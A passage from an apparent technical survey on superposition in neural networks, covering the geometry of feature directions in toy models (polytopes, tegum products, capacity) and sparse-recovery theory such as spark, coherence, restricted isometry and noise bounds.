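The sum includes j = i, so a direction perpendicular to all others has D_i = 1. A feature that the model ignores counts as D_i = 0. For unit vectors, 1/D_i − 1 is the sum of direction i's squared dot products with all other directions.

In an antipodal pair, the sum is 1 + 1, so D_i = 1/2. In a triangle, it is 1 + 2·(1/2)² = 3/2, so D_i = 2/3. In a tetrahedron, the four directions overlap by −1/3, so the sum is 1 + 3/9 = 4/3 and D_i = 3/4. In a pentagon, the sum is 1 + 2(0.31)² + 2(0.81)² = 5/2, so D_i = 2/5.

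A square antiprism consists of two parallel squares, one rotated 45 degrees relative to the other. When it is inscribed in a unit sphere with the squares at heights ±1/√3, the sum is 8/3 and D_i = 3/8. D_i depends on this height, and is 0.366 if all edges have equal length.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Overlaps of one direction with the others | D_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
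| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −0.50 (two) | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −0.33 (three) | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 (two), −0.81 (two) | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 0.33 (two), 0.14 (two), −0.33 (one), −0.80 (two) | 3/8 |

In all five polytopes, the vectors form a unit-length tight frame in their own subspace. For m such vectors in r dimensions, the squared dot products of any one vector with all m vectors, including itself, sum to m/r, so D_i = r/m.

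The dimensionalities of individual features in the trained networks clustered at these five fractions and at 0. The plateau at 1/2 came from antipodal pairs. A geometric limit helps to explain why these pairs are so common. If no overlap is positive, the network reproduces every input with one active feature exactly, without any bias. At most 2d unit vectors in d dimensions can satisfy this condition. The proof takes one of the vectors, w, and projects the rest onto the space perpendicular to it. The projections of two vectors u and v have overlap ⟨u, v⟩ − ⟨u, w⟩⟨v, w⟩, which is still not positive because the product of two non-positive numbers is not negative. Only −w can project to zero, so each step removes one dimension and at most two vectors.

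Antipodal pairs reach this limit of two features per dimension. Triangles and tetrahedra also avoid positive overlaps, but they store only 1.5 and 1.33 features per dimension. Their features interfere less when several are active, because each feature's squared overlaps with the others add up to 1/2 in a triangle and 1/3 in a tetrahedron, compared with 1 in a pair. Pentagons and square antiprisms hold more than two features per dimension, so they must have some positive overlaps.

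### The Thomson problem and tegum products

The Thomson problem is to find the arrangement of equal electric charges on a sphere that minimizes their total energy, the sum of 1/distance over all pairs. Four charges form a tetrahedron, five a triangular bipyramid, six an octahedron, seven a pentagonal bipyramid and eight a square antiprism.

Elhage and colleagues noticed that their networks solve a related problem. If a fixed number of equally important features have unit vectors and the biases are zero, the only part of L_1 that can vary is the sum of ReLU(⟨w_i, w_j⟩)² over pairs. This sum acts like an energy in which only directions less than 90 degrees apart repel each other. In both problems, the antiprism has lower energy than the more familiar cube. The corners of a cube also have D_i = 3/8, but each has three positive overlaps of 1/3, whose squares add up to 0.33, compared with 0.26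 in the antiprism.

The toy network had 30 dimensions, however, while the classical Thomson problem has three. The proposed link is the tegum product, which places several polytopes in mutually perpendicular subspaces, all centred on the origin. In a pentagonal bipyramid, for example, five directions form a pentagon in a plane and the other two form an antipodal pair perpendicular to it. Each of the five features in the pentagon gets 2/5 of a dimension and each of the two in the pair gets 1/2, rather than all seven getting 3/7. These fractions add up to the three available dimensions. Similarly, a triangular bipyramid is a triangle plus an antipodal pair, and an octahedron is three antipodal pairs.

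Features in different factors of a tegum product never interfere, which limits how many interfering features can add up on one input. Elhage and colleagues suggest that solutions in many dimensions are often tegum products of one-, two- or three-dimensional shapes, so solutions to the three-dimensional problem appear as factors. The trained networks support this, since they produced features at 2/3 and 1/2 rather than at 3/5, the value that an even division of a triangular bipyramid would require.

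These products are not always the tightest packings. In the pentagonal bipyramid, the squared overlaps over all ordered pairs of distinct vectors add up to 9.5, compared with 9.33 for a tight frame of seven unit vectors in three dimensions. Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably at least partly peculiar to their model.

### Unequal and correlated features

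Real features differ in frequency, and many occur together. Small differences distort the shapes, and larger ones replace them with different shapes. Elhage and colleagues started from a pentagon of features that were each active on 5% of inputs, and changed the frequency of one. The other four moved away from that feature as it became more common and closer to it as it became rarer. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution switched to two antipodal pairs and dropped the rare feature. Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts the weights, often got stuck in the worse of the two shapes, so they trained each network several times and kept the best result.

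Correlations determine which features share a dimension. Networks representing two pairs of features in a plane made the members of each pair perpendicular when they were always active together. Any overlap between such features causes interference every time they occur, however sparse the features are. When the members of a pair were never active together, the networks placed them opposite each other, where the negative overlap did no harm.

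A larger network with two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions gave each set its own nearly orthogonal basis. Only features from different sets overlapped substantially. If the features in a language model behave this way, those active on one kind of text could interfere with each other much less than the overlaps across the whole dictionary would suggest.

The networks place correlated features side by side when there is no room to make them perpendicular. Three correlated pairs in a plane formed a hexagon with the two features of each pair next to each other, a shape that six independent features do not take. As all the features became more frequent, the features in each pair merged, so the network stored only their sum, (a + b)/√2, and lost their difference. No pair had merged when features were active on up to about 5% of inputs, and all three had merged by about 25%.

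Shi and colleagues describe later experiments by Prieto and colleagues in which correlated features help to reconstruct one another. The models in these experiments formed clusters and circles like those reported in language models when they had few dimensions or when weight decay shrank their weights during training. In such cases, the overlap between features carries information about which features tend to occur together, so the usual view of interference as noise to be minimized doesn't fit.

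### Dividing up a limited capacity

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) treats the arrangement as a division of limited capacity among features. A feature's capacity is the same quantity as its dimensionality D_i. It lies between 0 and 1, and the capacities of all features add up to at most d. If more capacity for a feature never raises the loss, the best division follows a rule from economics: a small increase in capacity must reduce the loss equally for any two features that share dimensions. A feature gets a full dimension if extra capacity would reduce the loss by more than this even when the feature already has one, and it gets none if even its first bit of capacity would reduce the loss by less.

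Whether features share at all depends on whether returns diminish. Scherlis and colleagues worked this out for a different network, which has to compute a weighted sum of squares, Σ v_i x_i², using only d neurons that square their inputs. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the loss is

(κ − 1) Σ_i (‖w_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} ⟨w_i, w_j⟩²,

where κ is the kurtosis, the average of x_i⁴. Sparse features have high kurtosis, because they are usually zero and occasionally large. A large κ gives more weight to representing features and less to interference.

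If the features' kurtosis κ is at most 3, the value for a normal distribution, the d most important features each get a dimension and the rest get none. If κ is above 3, features with importance v_i between 2λ/(κ − 1) and λ share dimensions, where λ is set so that the capacities add up to d. For features that are active with probability p and then uniform on a symmetric interval, κ = 9/(5p), so sharing requires p below 60%. At p = 5%, κ is 36, and features with importance between about 6% and 100% of λ share dimensions.

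Scherlis and colleagues also characterized all the matrices that use all d dimensions of capacity. The features must split into mutually perpendicular blocks, and each block must be a tight frame, though its vectors can have different lengths. Antipodal pairs, pentagons and their tegum products fit this description, and so does a single block that contains every feature. Their squaring network formed a single block, apart from features that it didn't represent or gave a full dimension. A network can therefore use all its capacity without forming small polytopes.

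"Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks" suggests that the ReLU network forms small blocks because vector lengths can then vary more freely. Within a block, a vector's squared length must be proportional to its capacity, but separate blocks can be scaled independently. This freedom can matter when features differ, but it cannot explain the antipodal pairs of equal features, since a single tight frame of 2d unit vectors in d dimensions also gives each feature half a dimension and the same length.

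### What saturated capacity proves

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, proved the block structure again by a different route. They work with the d × d matrix F = WWᵀ, which stays the same when someone relabels the features. Since the sum Σ_j ⟨w_i, w_j⟩² equals w_iᵀFw_i, the dimensionality of a feature is

D_i = ‖w_i‖⁴ / (w_iᵀFw_i).

Suppose that F has full rank. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to the vectors F^(1/2)w_i and F^(−1/2)w_i, gives

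‖w_i‖⁴ ≤ (w_iᵀFw_i)(w_iᵀF⁻¹w_i), and so D_i ≤ w_iᵀF⁻¹w_i.

Over all features, the right-hand sides add up to the trace of F⁻¹F, which is d, so the dimensionalities add up to at most d. If they add up to exactly d, the inequality must be an equality for every feature. The two vectors are then parallel, so Fw_i = λw_i for some number λ, and every feature direction is an eigenvector of F. Eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are perpendicular, so the features split into groups by eigenvalue. Within each group, the sum of w_i w_iᵀ is λ times the identity on the group's eigenspace, so the group is a tight frame for that eigenspace.

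For example, the F of the pentagonal bipyramid has eigenvalue 5/2 twice, for the plane of the pentagon, and eigenvalue 2 once, for the axis of the pair. Because these eigenvalues differ, the theorem separates the two factors.

The theorem assumes that training uses the model's capacity exactly, so that the features' dimensionalities add up to the number of dimensions, d. Ivanov and colleagues checked this in 3,200 training runs of the toy model, with 1,024 equally important features, 16 to 512 dimensions and sparsities from 0 to 0.99. The sum was approximately d throughout, but at high sparsity it fell slightly short and a few features spread over several eigenspaces. This is good evidence that the theorem approximately describes the toy model, although it holds least well in the sparsest cases.

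But the theorem doesn't imply that features form small polytopes. For 30 antipodal pairs in 30 dimensions, F is 2 times the identity and has only one eigenvalue, so all 60 features fall into one group, as they would for any other tight frame of 60 unit vectors. Ivanov and colleagues use the symmetries of the Gram matrix to classify shapes further, but this identifies a shape that training has already produced.

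Capacity also doesn't depend on the sign of an overlap. Reversing one arrow of a triangle changes neither F nor any D_i, but it turns two of the three overlaps from −1/2 to +1/2. The ReLU network then makes errors on single features that it didn't make before. To explain the shapes, we need both the limit on capacity and the fact that negative overlaps cause less error than positive ones in a ReLU network.

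### A loss that favours spread-out directions

*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) shows how much depends on the ReLU by replacing it with an odd power, t^m, in an otherwise similar network. The features have equal importance and are as likely to be negative as positive, and the network has no bias. The paper measures the gain, which is how far the loss falls below that of a network that always outputs zero.

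Without superposition, the best gain is proportional to pd. With superposition, and more than d^m features, they prove that the best gain lies between constant multiples of

min(p·d^m, d·p^(1/m)) and p·d^m.

When p is below d^(−m), the two bounds agree up to a constant, and the best gain is about d^(m−1) times what is possible without superposition. For m = 3 and d = 15, this requires p below 1/3,375. For more frequent features, a gap remains between the bounds, even with an additional upper bound proportional to d that holds for a class of distributions including the normal distribution. In numerical tests with 6,000 features in 10 and 15 dimensions, the gain grew as predicted for very rare features, but the results for more frequent ones were unclear.

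The proof of the lower bound uses finite fields to construct d^m directions with no overlap above a constant multiple of 1/√d. So for very rare features, a packing close to the Welch bound achieves the best order of gain. The leading interference term in this network's loss is the sum of ⟨w_i, w_j⟩^(2m) over pairs. Because the power is high, many small overlaps add much less to the loss than one large overlap. Because it is even, the sign of an overlap doesn't matter, so an antipodal pair is no better than two identical directions.

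These results show what is possible, but training may produce something else. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner think gradient descent is unlikely to arrive at such elaborate constructions.

### Larger models without small shapes

Small polytopes can disappear even with the ReLU. In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) trained networks on up to 8,192 equal features, with separate matrices for compressing and rebuilding. The product of these matrices plays the role of the Gram matrix. In a network with 512 features, each active on 4.5% of inputs, the product's diagonal entries were all close to 1.29 and its off-diagonal entries looked like random noise around zero. The biases were all close to −0.18. This uniformity increased as the number of features grew with p and the ratio d/n fixed.

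The reason lies in how many features are active at once. At p = 4.5%, about 23 of 512 features are active on one input, and about 370 of 8,192. If no few overlaps dominate, the interference at one output is a sum of many small contributions and follows a normal distribution. Individual overlaps then no longer matter, and the loss depends only on the variance of the interference. Cowsik and colleagues prove that, with the diagonal entries scaled to 1, this variance is at least

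((4p − 3p²)/12)·(n/d − 1).

At the minimum, the product matrix must be symmetric with all its non-zero eigenvalues equal, which makes the directions a tight frame. A test of this account used a matrix built by hand from d rows of a Hadamard matrix, with only its overall scale and one common bias tuned. Its loss matched that of the trained networks because the matrices have the same statistics, although the hand-built one has a pattern like a Persian rug and the trained ones look like noise.

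The scaled tight frame uses all the capacity, as the polytopes do, and gives each feature d/n of a dimension. So the large and small networks can both satisfy the saturated-capacity theorem. They differ in whether a feature has a few strong overlaps or many weak ones.

Cowsik and colleagues show that their solution is the best among arrangements with such uniform statistics, but other arrangements can sometimes do better. For example, when n = 2d and features are rare, antipodal pairs would have at most half the loss. A feature in an antipodal pair is misread only when its partner is also active, which contributes a loss of p²/6 per feature. With evenly spread overlaps, the interference has a variance of about p/3, which contributes about p²/3 per feature from inputs where the feature is active. False readings of inactive features add to this.

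It is unclear why the large networks didn't find them. In a large random starting matrix, no two directions are close to opposite, so training only weakly pushes a feature towards any particular partner. The stopping rule may also have mattered. Cowsik and colleagues ended training when the average loss over 100 batches was no lower than over the previous 100. In the runs of Elhage and colleagues, features reached their final arrangement through sudden jumps, which a run that stopped early would miss. The large networks also used separate matrices for compressing and rebuilding, unlike the 2022 model. An experiment that changed only the number of features from the 2022 setup could distinguish these explanations.

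A second way to spread out the overlap is to stop the network from dropping features. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used the 2022 architecture with features of unequal frequency, typically 1,000 of them in 10 to 100 dimensions. They modified weight decay so that it could either shrink the feature vectors or push their lengths towards 1. The networks stored mainly the most frequent features when weight decay shrank the vectors, but nearly all the features when it pushed their lengths towards 1.

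In most of these experiments, the crowding came from the number of stored features. Only one feature was active per input on average, so there was no crowding within each input of the kind Cowsik and colleagues describe. With ten or more stored features per dimension, far more than the two that antipodal pairs allow, many positive overlaps are unavoidable. For a wide range of frequency distributions, the loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/d, as expected if it comes from squared overlaps of about 1/d.

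About d²/2 of the most frequent features had vectors longer than 1, and their overlaps followed the Welch bound. Liu and colleagues connect this number to the limit of d(d + 1)/2 vectors for equiangular tight frames. The number of long vectors is suggestive of such a frame, but their overlaps are weak evidence for one, because random directions come almost as close to the bound. For 1,250 vectors in 50 dimensions, random directions have a mean squared overlap of 0.02, and the minimum is 0.0192. Liu and colleagues also note that exactly equal angles would not be optimal in their model, because frequent features benefit from smaller overlaps than rare ones.

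Small polytopes have appeared when the network had a ReLU output and non-negative features, the features were similar in frequency and importance, few stored features were active at once, and the network could drop features that didn't fit. Overlap spread out when the loss penalized negative overlaps as much as positive ones, when hundreds of features were active on the same input, or when training forced the network to store many more features than dimensions. A language model has to represent a very large number of concepts that differ greatly in frequency, so spread-out overlap is more plausible there, except probably among correlated features.

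## When known directions determine the active features

Suppose we know the dictionary W exactly, receive an activation vector h = Wx in which at most k features are active, and may use any method to find x. This is the easiest of the three recovery tasks, and mathematicians worked out most of its theory in the 2000s. They found several conditions under which h determines x. In 4,096 dimensions, the least restrictive condition allows up to 2,048 active features, while the one based on small overlaps between feature directions allows up to 32.

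### Spark

With more directions than dimensions, Wx = h has infinitely many solutions, so sparsity has to single one out. Suppose that two different codes x and y, each with at most k active features, give the same h. Then W(x − y) = 0. The difference x − y has at most 2k non-zero entries, so some set of 2k or fewer columns of W is linearly dependent. The spark of W is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent. If

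k < spark(W)/2,

no such pair of codes exists, and h determines x.

The condition is also necessary. If some set of at most 2k columns is linearly dependent, a nontrivial combination of them sums to zero. Moving half of the terms to the other side gives two different codes, each with at most k active features, that produce the same h. Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, credits this equivalence to Donoho and Elad and to Gribonval and Nielsen. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, define the spark condition as the requirement that different k-sparse codes give different activation vectors.

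Any two arrows of the colour triangle are linearly independent, but all three are not, so its spark is 3 and the condition allows only one active colour. We could recover two active colours earlier only because we did not allow negative amounts.

Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1. Random directions reach this maximum with probability one. Almost every dictionary in 4,096 dimensions therefore determines the active features when at most 2,048 are active, whether it contains ten thousand directions or a trillion.

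This guarantee is much weaker in practice. With 16,384 features and 20 of them active, a search through every possible active set would test about 10⁶⁶ sets. Finding the best k-sparse code is NP-hard in general, as noted in *The Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning* (Vainsencher, Mannor and Bruckstein, 2010), so nobody expects a fast method that works for every dictionary. Computing the spark is at least as hard, according to *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009). Two directions a millionth of a degree apart also count as fully independent under the spark, although very slight noise would make them indistinguishable.

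### From small overlaps to a guarantee

Coherence gives a lower bound on the spark that anyone can compute. Suppose that p unit-length columns are dependent, so that c_1 w_1 + … + c_p w_p = 0, and number them so that c_1 is the largest coefficient in absolute value. Taking the inner product with w_1 gives

c_1 = −(c_2 ⟨w_1, w_2⟩ + … + c_p ⟨w_1, w_p⟩), and so |c_1| ≤ (p − 1)μ|c_1|.

This requires p ≥ 1 + 1/μ. The argument is known as diagonal dominance: if each diagonal entry of a p × p block of the Gram matrix exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, the block is invertible. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and h determines x whenever

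k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

The coherence condition is sufficient for uniqueness but can be much stricter than necessary. Bruckstein and colleagues drew a random 100 × 200 matrix with a coherence of 0.424. Its spark is 101, so codes with up to 50 active features are unique, but the coherence condition guarantees uniqueness only for a single active feature. The condition is exact for a regular simplex, where μ = 1/d and the condition requires k < (d + 1)/2, which is half the spark.

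### Two fast algorithms

The coherence condition also guarantees that two fast algorithms find x. Basis pursuit replaces the number of active features with the sum of their absolute strengths:

minimize |y_1| + … + |y_n| subject to Wy = h.

This sum is called the ℓ1 norm, and the problem is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. Orthogonal matching pursuit instead builds the code one feature at a time. It picks the direction with the largest absolute inner product with h, fits h as closely as possible with that direction, and subtracts the fit from h. It then picks the direction that best matches the remainder, refits h using all the directions chosen so far, and repeats these steps until nothing remains.

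Tropp found a single condition that covers both algorithms. Let S be the set of active features. For each inactive direction w_j, take the combination of active directions, Σ_{i∈S} c_i w_i, that comes closest to it. The exact recovery condition requires

Σ_{i∈S} |c_i| < 1 for every inactive feature j.

As long as matching pursuit has picked only active directions, its remainder r is a combination of active directions. For an inactive direction w_j, the inner product ⟨w_j, r⟩ equals Σ c_i ⟨w_i, r⟩, which is smaller in absolute value than the largest of the |⟨w_i, r⟩|. So the next pick is active too, and after at most k picks the algorithm has found all the active directions.

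Basis pursuit recovers x because x has a smaller total absolute strength than any other code for h. Replacing each inactive direction in another code with its closest combination of active directions leaves the sum equal to h, because h is itself a combination of active directions. This replacement turns the code into x and reduces its total absolute strength.

For matching pursuit, the condition is also close to necessary. If k-sparse codes are unique but the condition fails for some active set, then some strengths on that set can make the algorithm choose an inactive feature at its first step. For basis pursuit, the condition is sufficient but not always necessary.

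### The Babel function

To use the exact recovery condition, we would have to know which features are active. Tropp therefore bounds it for every possible set, using the Babel function μ₁(k), the largest total absolute overlap between one direction and any k others. Both algorithms recover every code with k active features if

μ₁(k − 1) + μ₁(k) < 1.

Since no overlap exceeds μ, the left-hand side is at most (2k − 1)μ, which gives the coherence condition again. The Babel condition allows more active features when each direction has a few large overlaps and many tiny ones. In Tropp's example, directions i and j overlap by β^|i−j|. For β = 1/5 the coherence is 0.2, so the coherence condition allows only two active features. But the total overlap of one direction with all the others never exceeds 1/2, so both algorithms recover any finite number of active features. These directions are linearly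 independent vectors in an infinite-dimensional space, so the example involves no superposition.

Basis pursuit can fail to find a code even when that code is unique. If W consists of two orthonormal bases, codes are unique for k below 1/μ, but basis pursuit is guaranteed to find them only for k below about 0.91/μ. Tropp reports that this limit is sharp.

### The square-root limit

When n is much larger than d, the Welch bound keeps the coherence from falling much below 1/√d, so the coherence condition allows at most about (1 + √d)/2 active features. For very large n, this is 14 features in 768 dimensions, 32 in 4,096 and 55 in 12,288. Bruckstein and colleagues state a limit of √d/2 for all dictionaries with n > d, but the simplex is a counterexample, with a limit of (d + 1)/2. The limit falls quickly as directions are added, to about 0.7√d at n = 2d.

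This limit also applies to the Babel function, μ₁(k). Kümmerle and Mixon (2026), in *Explicit restricted isometries with k = m^(2/3−o(1))*, cite a proof by Schnass and Vandergheynst that μ₁(k) is at least k times the Welch bound when k² < n − 1.

Random directions do somewhat worse than the limit. Vainsencher and colleagues prove that μ₁(k) is at most 1/2 with high probability if k is well below √d/(10 ln n). For 100,000 directions in GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions, this expression is less than 1, so the theorem doesn't cover even one active feature. Adding up the failure probabilities of all possible sets, as in the random packing argument, gives a guarantee for 11 active features at this size.

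### The null space property

The square-root limit applies to what overlaps can certify, not to what basis pursuit can do. The exact condition for basis pursuit concerns the null space of W, the vectors v with Wv = 0. The null space property of order k requires that, for every non-zero v in the null space and every set S of k features,

Σ_{i∈S} |v_i| < Σ_{i∉S} |v_i|.

In other words, no k entries of v may make up half or more of its total absolute size. If x is active only on S, any other code for h has the form x + v. When the property holds, adding v reduces the total on S by at most Σ_{i∈S} |v_i| and adds more than that elsewhere, so x has the smallest total. If the property fails for some v and S, the part of v on S and the negative of the rest are two codes for the same h. The code on S has k active features, but its total is at least as large as the other code's, so basis pursuit may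 not return it. The property is therefore necessary and sufficient for basis pursuit to recover every k-sparse code.

The coherence condition follows from a bound on the entries of any v with Wv = 0. Taking the inner product of this equation with w_i gives |v_i| ≤ μ(‖v‖₁ − |v_i|), where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Each entry therefore contributes at most a fraction μ/(1 + μ) of that sum, and any k entries contribute less than half if k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that k entries can all reach the maximum fraction at once.

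### Restricted isometry

Most positive results use a stronger property that also handles noise. W has the restricted isometry property of order k with constant δ if

(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Wx‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

for every x with at most k non-zero entries. Equivalently, the eigenvalues of every k × k block of the Gram matrix lie within δ of 1. Write δ_k for the smallest constant that works. If δ_2k is below 1, no 2k columns are dependent and codes are unique. If it is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse code.

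This property is sufficient for recovery but not necessary. Stretching the activation space along one axis changes the lengths of vectors and can destroy the property. But the stretching leaves the null space of W unchanged, so basis pursuit still recovers the same codes.

Random matrices satisfy the property for far larger k than the coherence condition guarantees. Bourgain, Dilworth and colleagues (2010), in *Explicit constructions of RIP matrices and related problems*, recall that a matrix with random entries ±1/√d satisfies the property with high probability for k of order d/log(2n/d), and that no matrix can do better by more than a constant factor. Equivalently, d must be of order k log(n/k), whereas the coherence condition needs about 4k² dimensions. Garg and colleagues use the k log(n/k) result as their benchmark for nonlinear decoding.

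The property is very hard to check for a given matrix because the definition covers every set of k columns, and *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general. A search can disprove the property by finding a bad set, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the property holds. We also can't assume that a trained network has the property because random matrices do, since training doesn't draw its directions at random.

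### Explicit constructions

Random matrices work well, but it is surprisingly hard to construct an equally good matrix explicitly, meaning by computing its entries without chance. For a long time, all explicit constructions relied on the coherence bound δ_k ≤ (k − 1)μ, which limited k to about √d. Bourgain and colleagues passed that limit by showing that the positive and negative contributions of many overlaps partly cancel. Ford, Kutzarova and Shakan (2021), in *Explicit RIP matrices*, improved the exponent of d to 1/2 + 8.15 × 10⁻⁸, but at GPT-3's width this would raise k by less than one part in a million over √d.

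In November 2026, Kümmerle and Mixon raised the exponent to 2/3. They gave up low coherence by allowing some large overlaps in their dictionary, about d^(−1/3), while the rest are tiny, about d^(−2/3). They chose the directions so that every small group contains few strongly overlapping pairs, then bounded the effects of the large and tiny overlaps separately. Their proof uses only the absolute values of the overlaps. The limit for such proofs is d^(2/3), not √d as many researchers had thought. The result holds as d grows, so it gives no firm number for 4,096 dimensions.

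Such constructions still fall well short of random matrices. In *Explicit Construction of RIP Matrices Is Ramsey‐Hard*, Gamarnik (2019) points out that the construction by Bourgain and colleagues works only when d is nearly as large as n. He links progress for much larger n to a hard problem in Ramsey theory, the study of unavoidable patterns in large structures.

Minimizing coherence can even be harmful. Combining the standard basis with a Hadamard matrix gives the lowest coherence that two orthonormal bases can have, which is 1/64 in 4,096 dimensions. But some sets of 64 directions from one basis have the same sum as 64 directions from the other, so if all the features in one of these sets are active at strength 1, no decoder can determine which set it is.

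### Almost every set instead of every set

A worst-case guarantee fails if even one set of k active features can't be recovered, but such sets may be extremely rare. For a dictionary of spikes and sinusoids, whose coherence is also 1/√d, the worst-case theory covers fewer than √d active features. Bruckstein and colleagues describe simulations with this dictionary in which basis pursuit typically succeeded with up to about d/4 active features.

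Whether basis pursuit recovers x can depend on the signs of the active features as well as on which features are active. It returns x if the active directions are independent and there is a vector u whose inner product is 1 with the direction of every positive feature, −1 with that of every negative feature, and strictly between −1 and 1 with every inactive direction. For any other code y that produces h, Σ |y_i| is then at least Σ y_i ⟨w_i, u⟩ = ⟨h, u⟩ = Σ |x_i|, with equality only if y uses no inactive direction, which independence rules out.

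If we choose u as a combination of active directions, its inner product with an inactive w_j is Σ ±c_i, where the c_i are the coefficients from Tropp's condition and the signs are those of the active features. When overlaps are about 1/√d, each c_i is also about 1/√d. Tropp's condition adds up the absolute values, which gives k/√d and reaches 1 at k = √d. With random signs, the sum is typically √(k/d), and the largest of n such sums is about √(2k·ln n/d). This maximum stays below 1 until k is about d/(2 ln n).

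Tropp (2008) and Candès and Plan (2009) proved results of this kind for fixed dictionaries. The coherence only has to be below a constant divided by log n, but the dictionary must also have a small spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. The square of this norm is at least n/d, with equality for tight frames. When the square is close to n/d, the directions don't crowd around any one line, and a randomly chosen set of them is very likely to be nearly orthogonal as a group. For random active sets with random signs, ℓ1 minimization then succeeds with high probability for k up to a constant times d/log n. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

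For Gaussian random directions, Bruckstein and colleagues report that, as the problem grows, recovery changes from success to failure at a sharp threshold in k, which is about d/(2 ln(n/d)) when n is much larger than d. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, this is about 370. The change is visible even with their 100 × 200 matrix, where both algorithms recovered codes with up to 26 active features and failed more and more often beyond that.

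We can't safely assume either kind of randomness for a neural network. Features that occur together in text are not a random set, and the signs are all the same because the linear model has no negative strengths. But flipping the sign of x_i has the same effect as reversing w_i, so we can treat the orientations of the dictionary's directions as random instead of the signs. For most choices of which way each direction points, most sets of non-negative features are recoverable. A dictionary whose overlaps are mostly positive could be one of the exceptions.

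### Non-negative strengths

If strengths are known to be non-negative, the decoder has fewer codes to rule out and can minimize the sum y_1 + … + y_n over non-negative codes with Wy = h. The vector u then needs an inner product of 1 with every active direction and less than 1 with every inactive one. Inner products with inactive directions can be strongly negative without preventing recovery, much as negative overlaps caused no error in the ReLU network when a single feature was active.

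Donoho and Tanner expressed this geometrically in 2005, using the polytope spanned by the n feature directions and the origin. The decoder recovers every non-negative code with k active features if and only if every k directions span a face of this polytope, meaning a flat piece of its surface whose only corners are those k directions. They call a polytope with this property outwardly k-neighbourly. In the colour triangle of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, every two corners span an edge but all three together span no face, which is why the limit was two active colours.

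Neighbourly polytopes show that exact recovery doesn't require nearly orthogonal directions at all. Choose n different numbers t and give each feature the direction (1, t, t², …, t^(d−1)), scaled to unit length. Suppose that k features are active, with k at most (d − 1)/2, and consider the polynomial

q(t) = (t − t_1)²(t − t_2)² … (t − t_k)²,

where t_1 to t_k belong to the active features. Its degree is at most d − 1, so its value at each t is an inner product between a fixed vector and the unscaled direction for t. That vector is perpendicular to every active direction and therefore to h, but has a positive inner product with every inactive direction. A non-negative code for h thus cannot contain any inactive feature. In 4,096 dimensions, this allows 2,047 active features for any n. When n is large, however, neighbouring directions almost coincide, and a little noise is enough to confuse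 them.

For random directions, non-negativity helps less as features are added. With n = 2d Gaussian directions, it raises the typical threshold from about 0.385d to 0.558d active features. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the same theory gives a rise from about 370 to 420.

### Noise

Real activation vectors are never exact sums of k directions, so suppose h = Wx + z, where the noise z has length at most η. *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* (Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov, 2006) notes that finding sparse codes is unstable in general, but proves that it is stable when the directions are incoherent and the code is sparse enough.

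Let a decoder return any k-sparse code x̂ for which Wx̂ is within η of h. Then W(x̂ − x) has length at most 2η. If W never shrinks a vector with 2k non-zero entries to less than σ times its length, the error satisfies

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ 2η/σ.

The conditions differ in how well they control σ:

| Condition of order k | Necessary as well as sufficient? | Largest k for d = 4,096 and n = 1,000,000 | What it ensures about σ² |
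|---|---|---|---|
| Spark | Yes, for uniqueness | 2,048 | Only that it is above 0 |
| Coherence | No | At most 32 | At least 1 − (2k − 1)μ |
| Babel function | No | At most 32 | At least 1 − μ₁(2k − 1), if this is positive |
| Null space property | Yes, for basis pursuit | Of order d/log(n/d) | Only that it is above 0 |
| Restricted isometry | No | Of order d/log(n/d) | At least 1 − δ_2k |
| Outward neighbourliness | Yes, for non-negative codes of least sum | At least 2,047 | Nothing |

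With a coherence of 1/64, the error is at most 2.4η for 10 active features and 7.2η for 30. Practical algorithms pay an additional price. For basis pursuit with an error tolerance, the theorem that Bruckstein and colleagues quote requires k < (1 + 1/μ)/4, half the noiseless limit. Matching pursuit finds the correct active set if

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2 − η/(μ·x_min),

where x_min is the strength of the weakest active feature. Suppose a thousand faint features, each at strength 0.01, act as noise. If their directions are nearly orthogonal with balanced signs, η is about 0.32. At a coherence of 1/64, this lowers the limit from 32 active features to 12 if each has a strength of at least 1. If the weakest has a strength of 0.5, the guarantee disappears.

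Restricted isometry deals with faint features more directly. *Fourier Ratio and Restricted Isometry via Entropic Descent* (2026) explains that restricted isometry controls both the effect of noise and the error from treating a code as sparser than it is, whereas an argument from the null space alone gives only exact recovery. Tropp has a weaker result for matching pursuit on arbitrary vectors. If μ₁(k) is at most 1/3, the method's k-term approximation of h has an error at most √(1 + 6k) times the smallest possible, or 11 times for k = 20. This bounds the error in reconstructing h but doesn't show that the method chose the right features.

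Typical performance under noise is again much better than these bounds guarantee. Bruckstein and colleagues repeated their experiment on 100 × 200 matrices with noise a tenth as long as the signal. Both methods usually kept the error in x below the length of the noise for up to about 15 active features. At a coherence of 0.424, the theorem for basis pursuit with noise doesn't cover even one active feature.

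## When one linear step is enough to read the features

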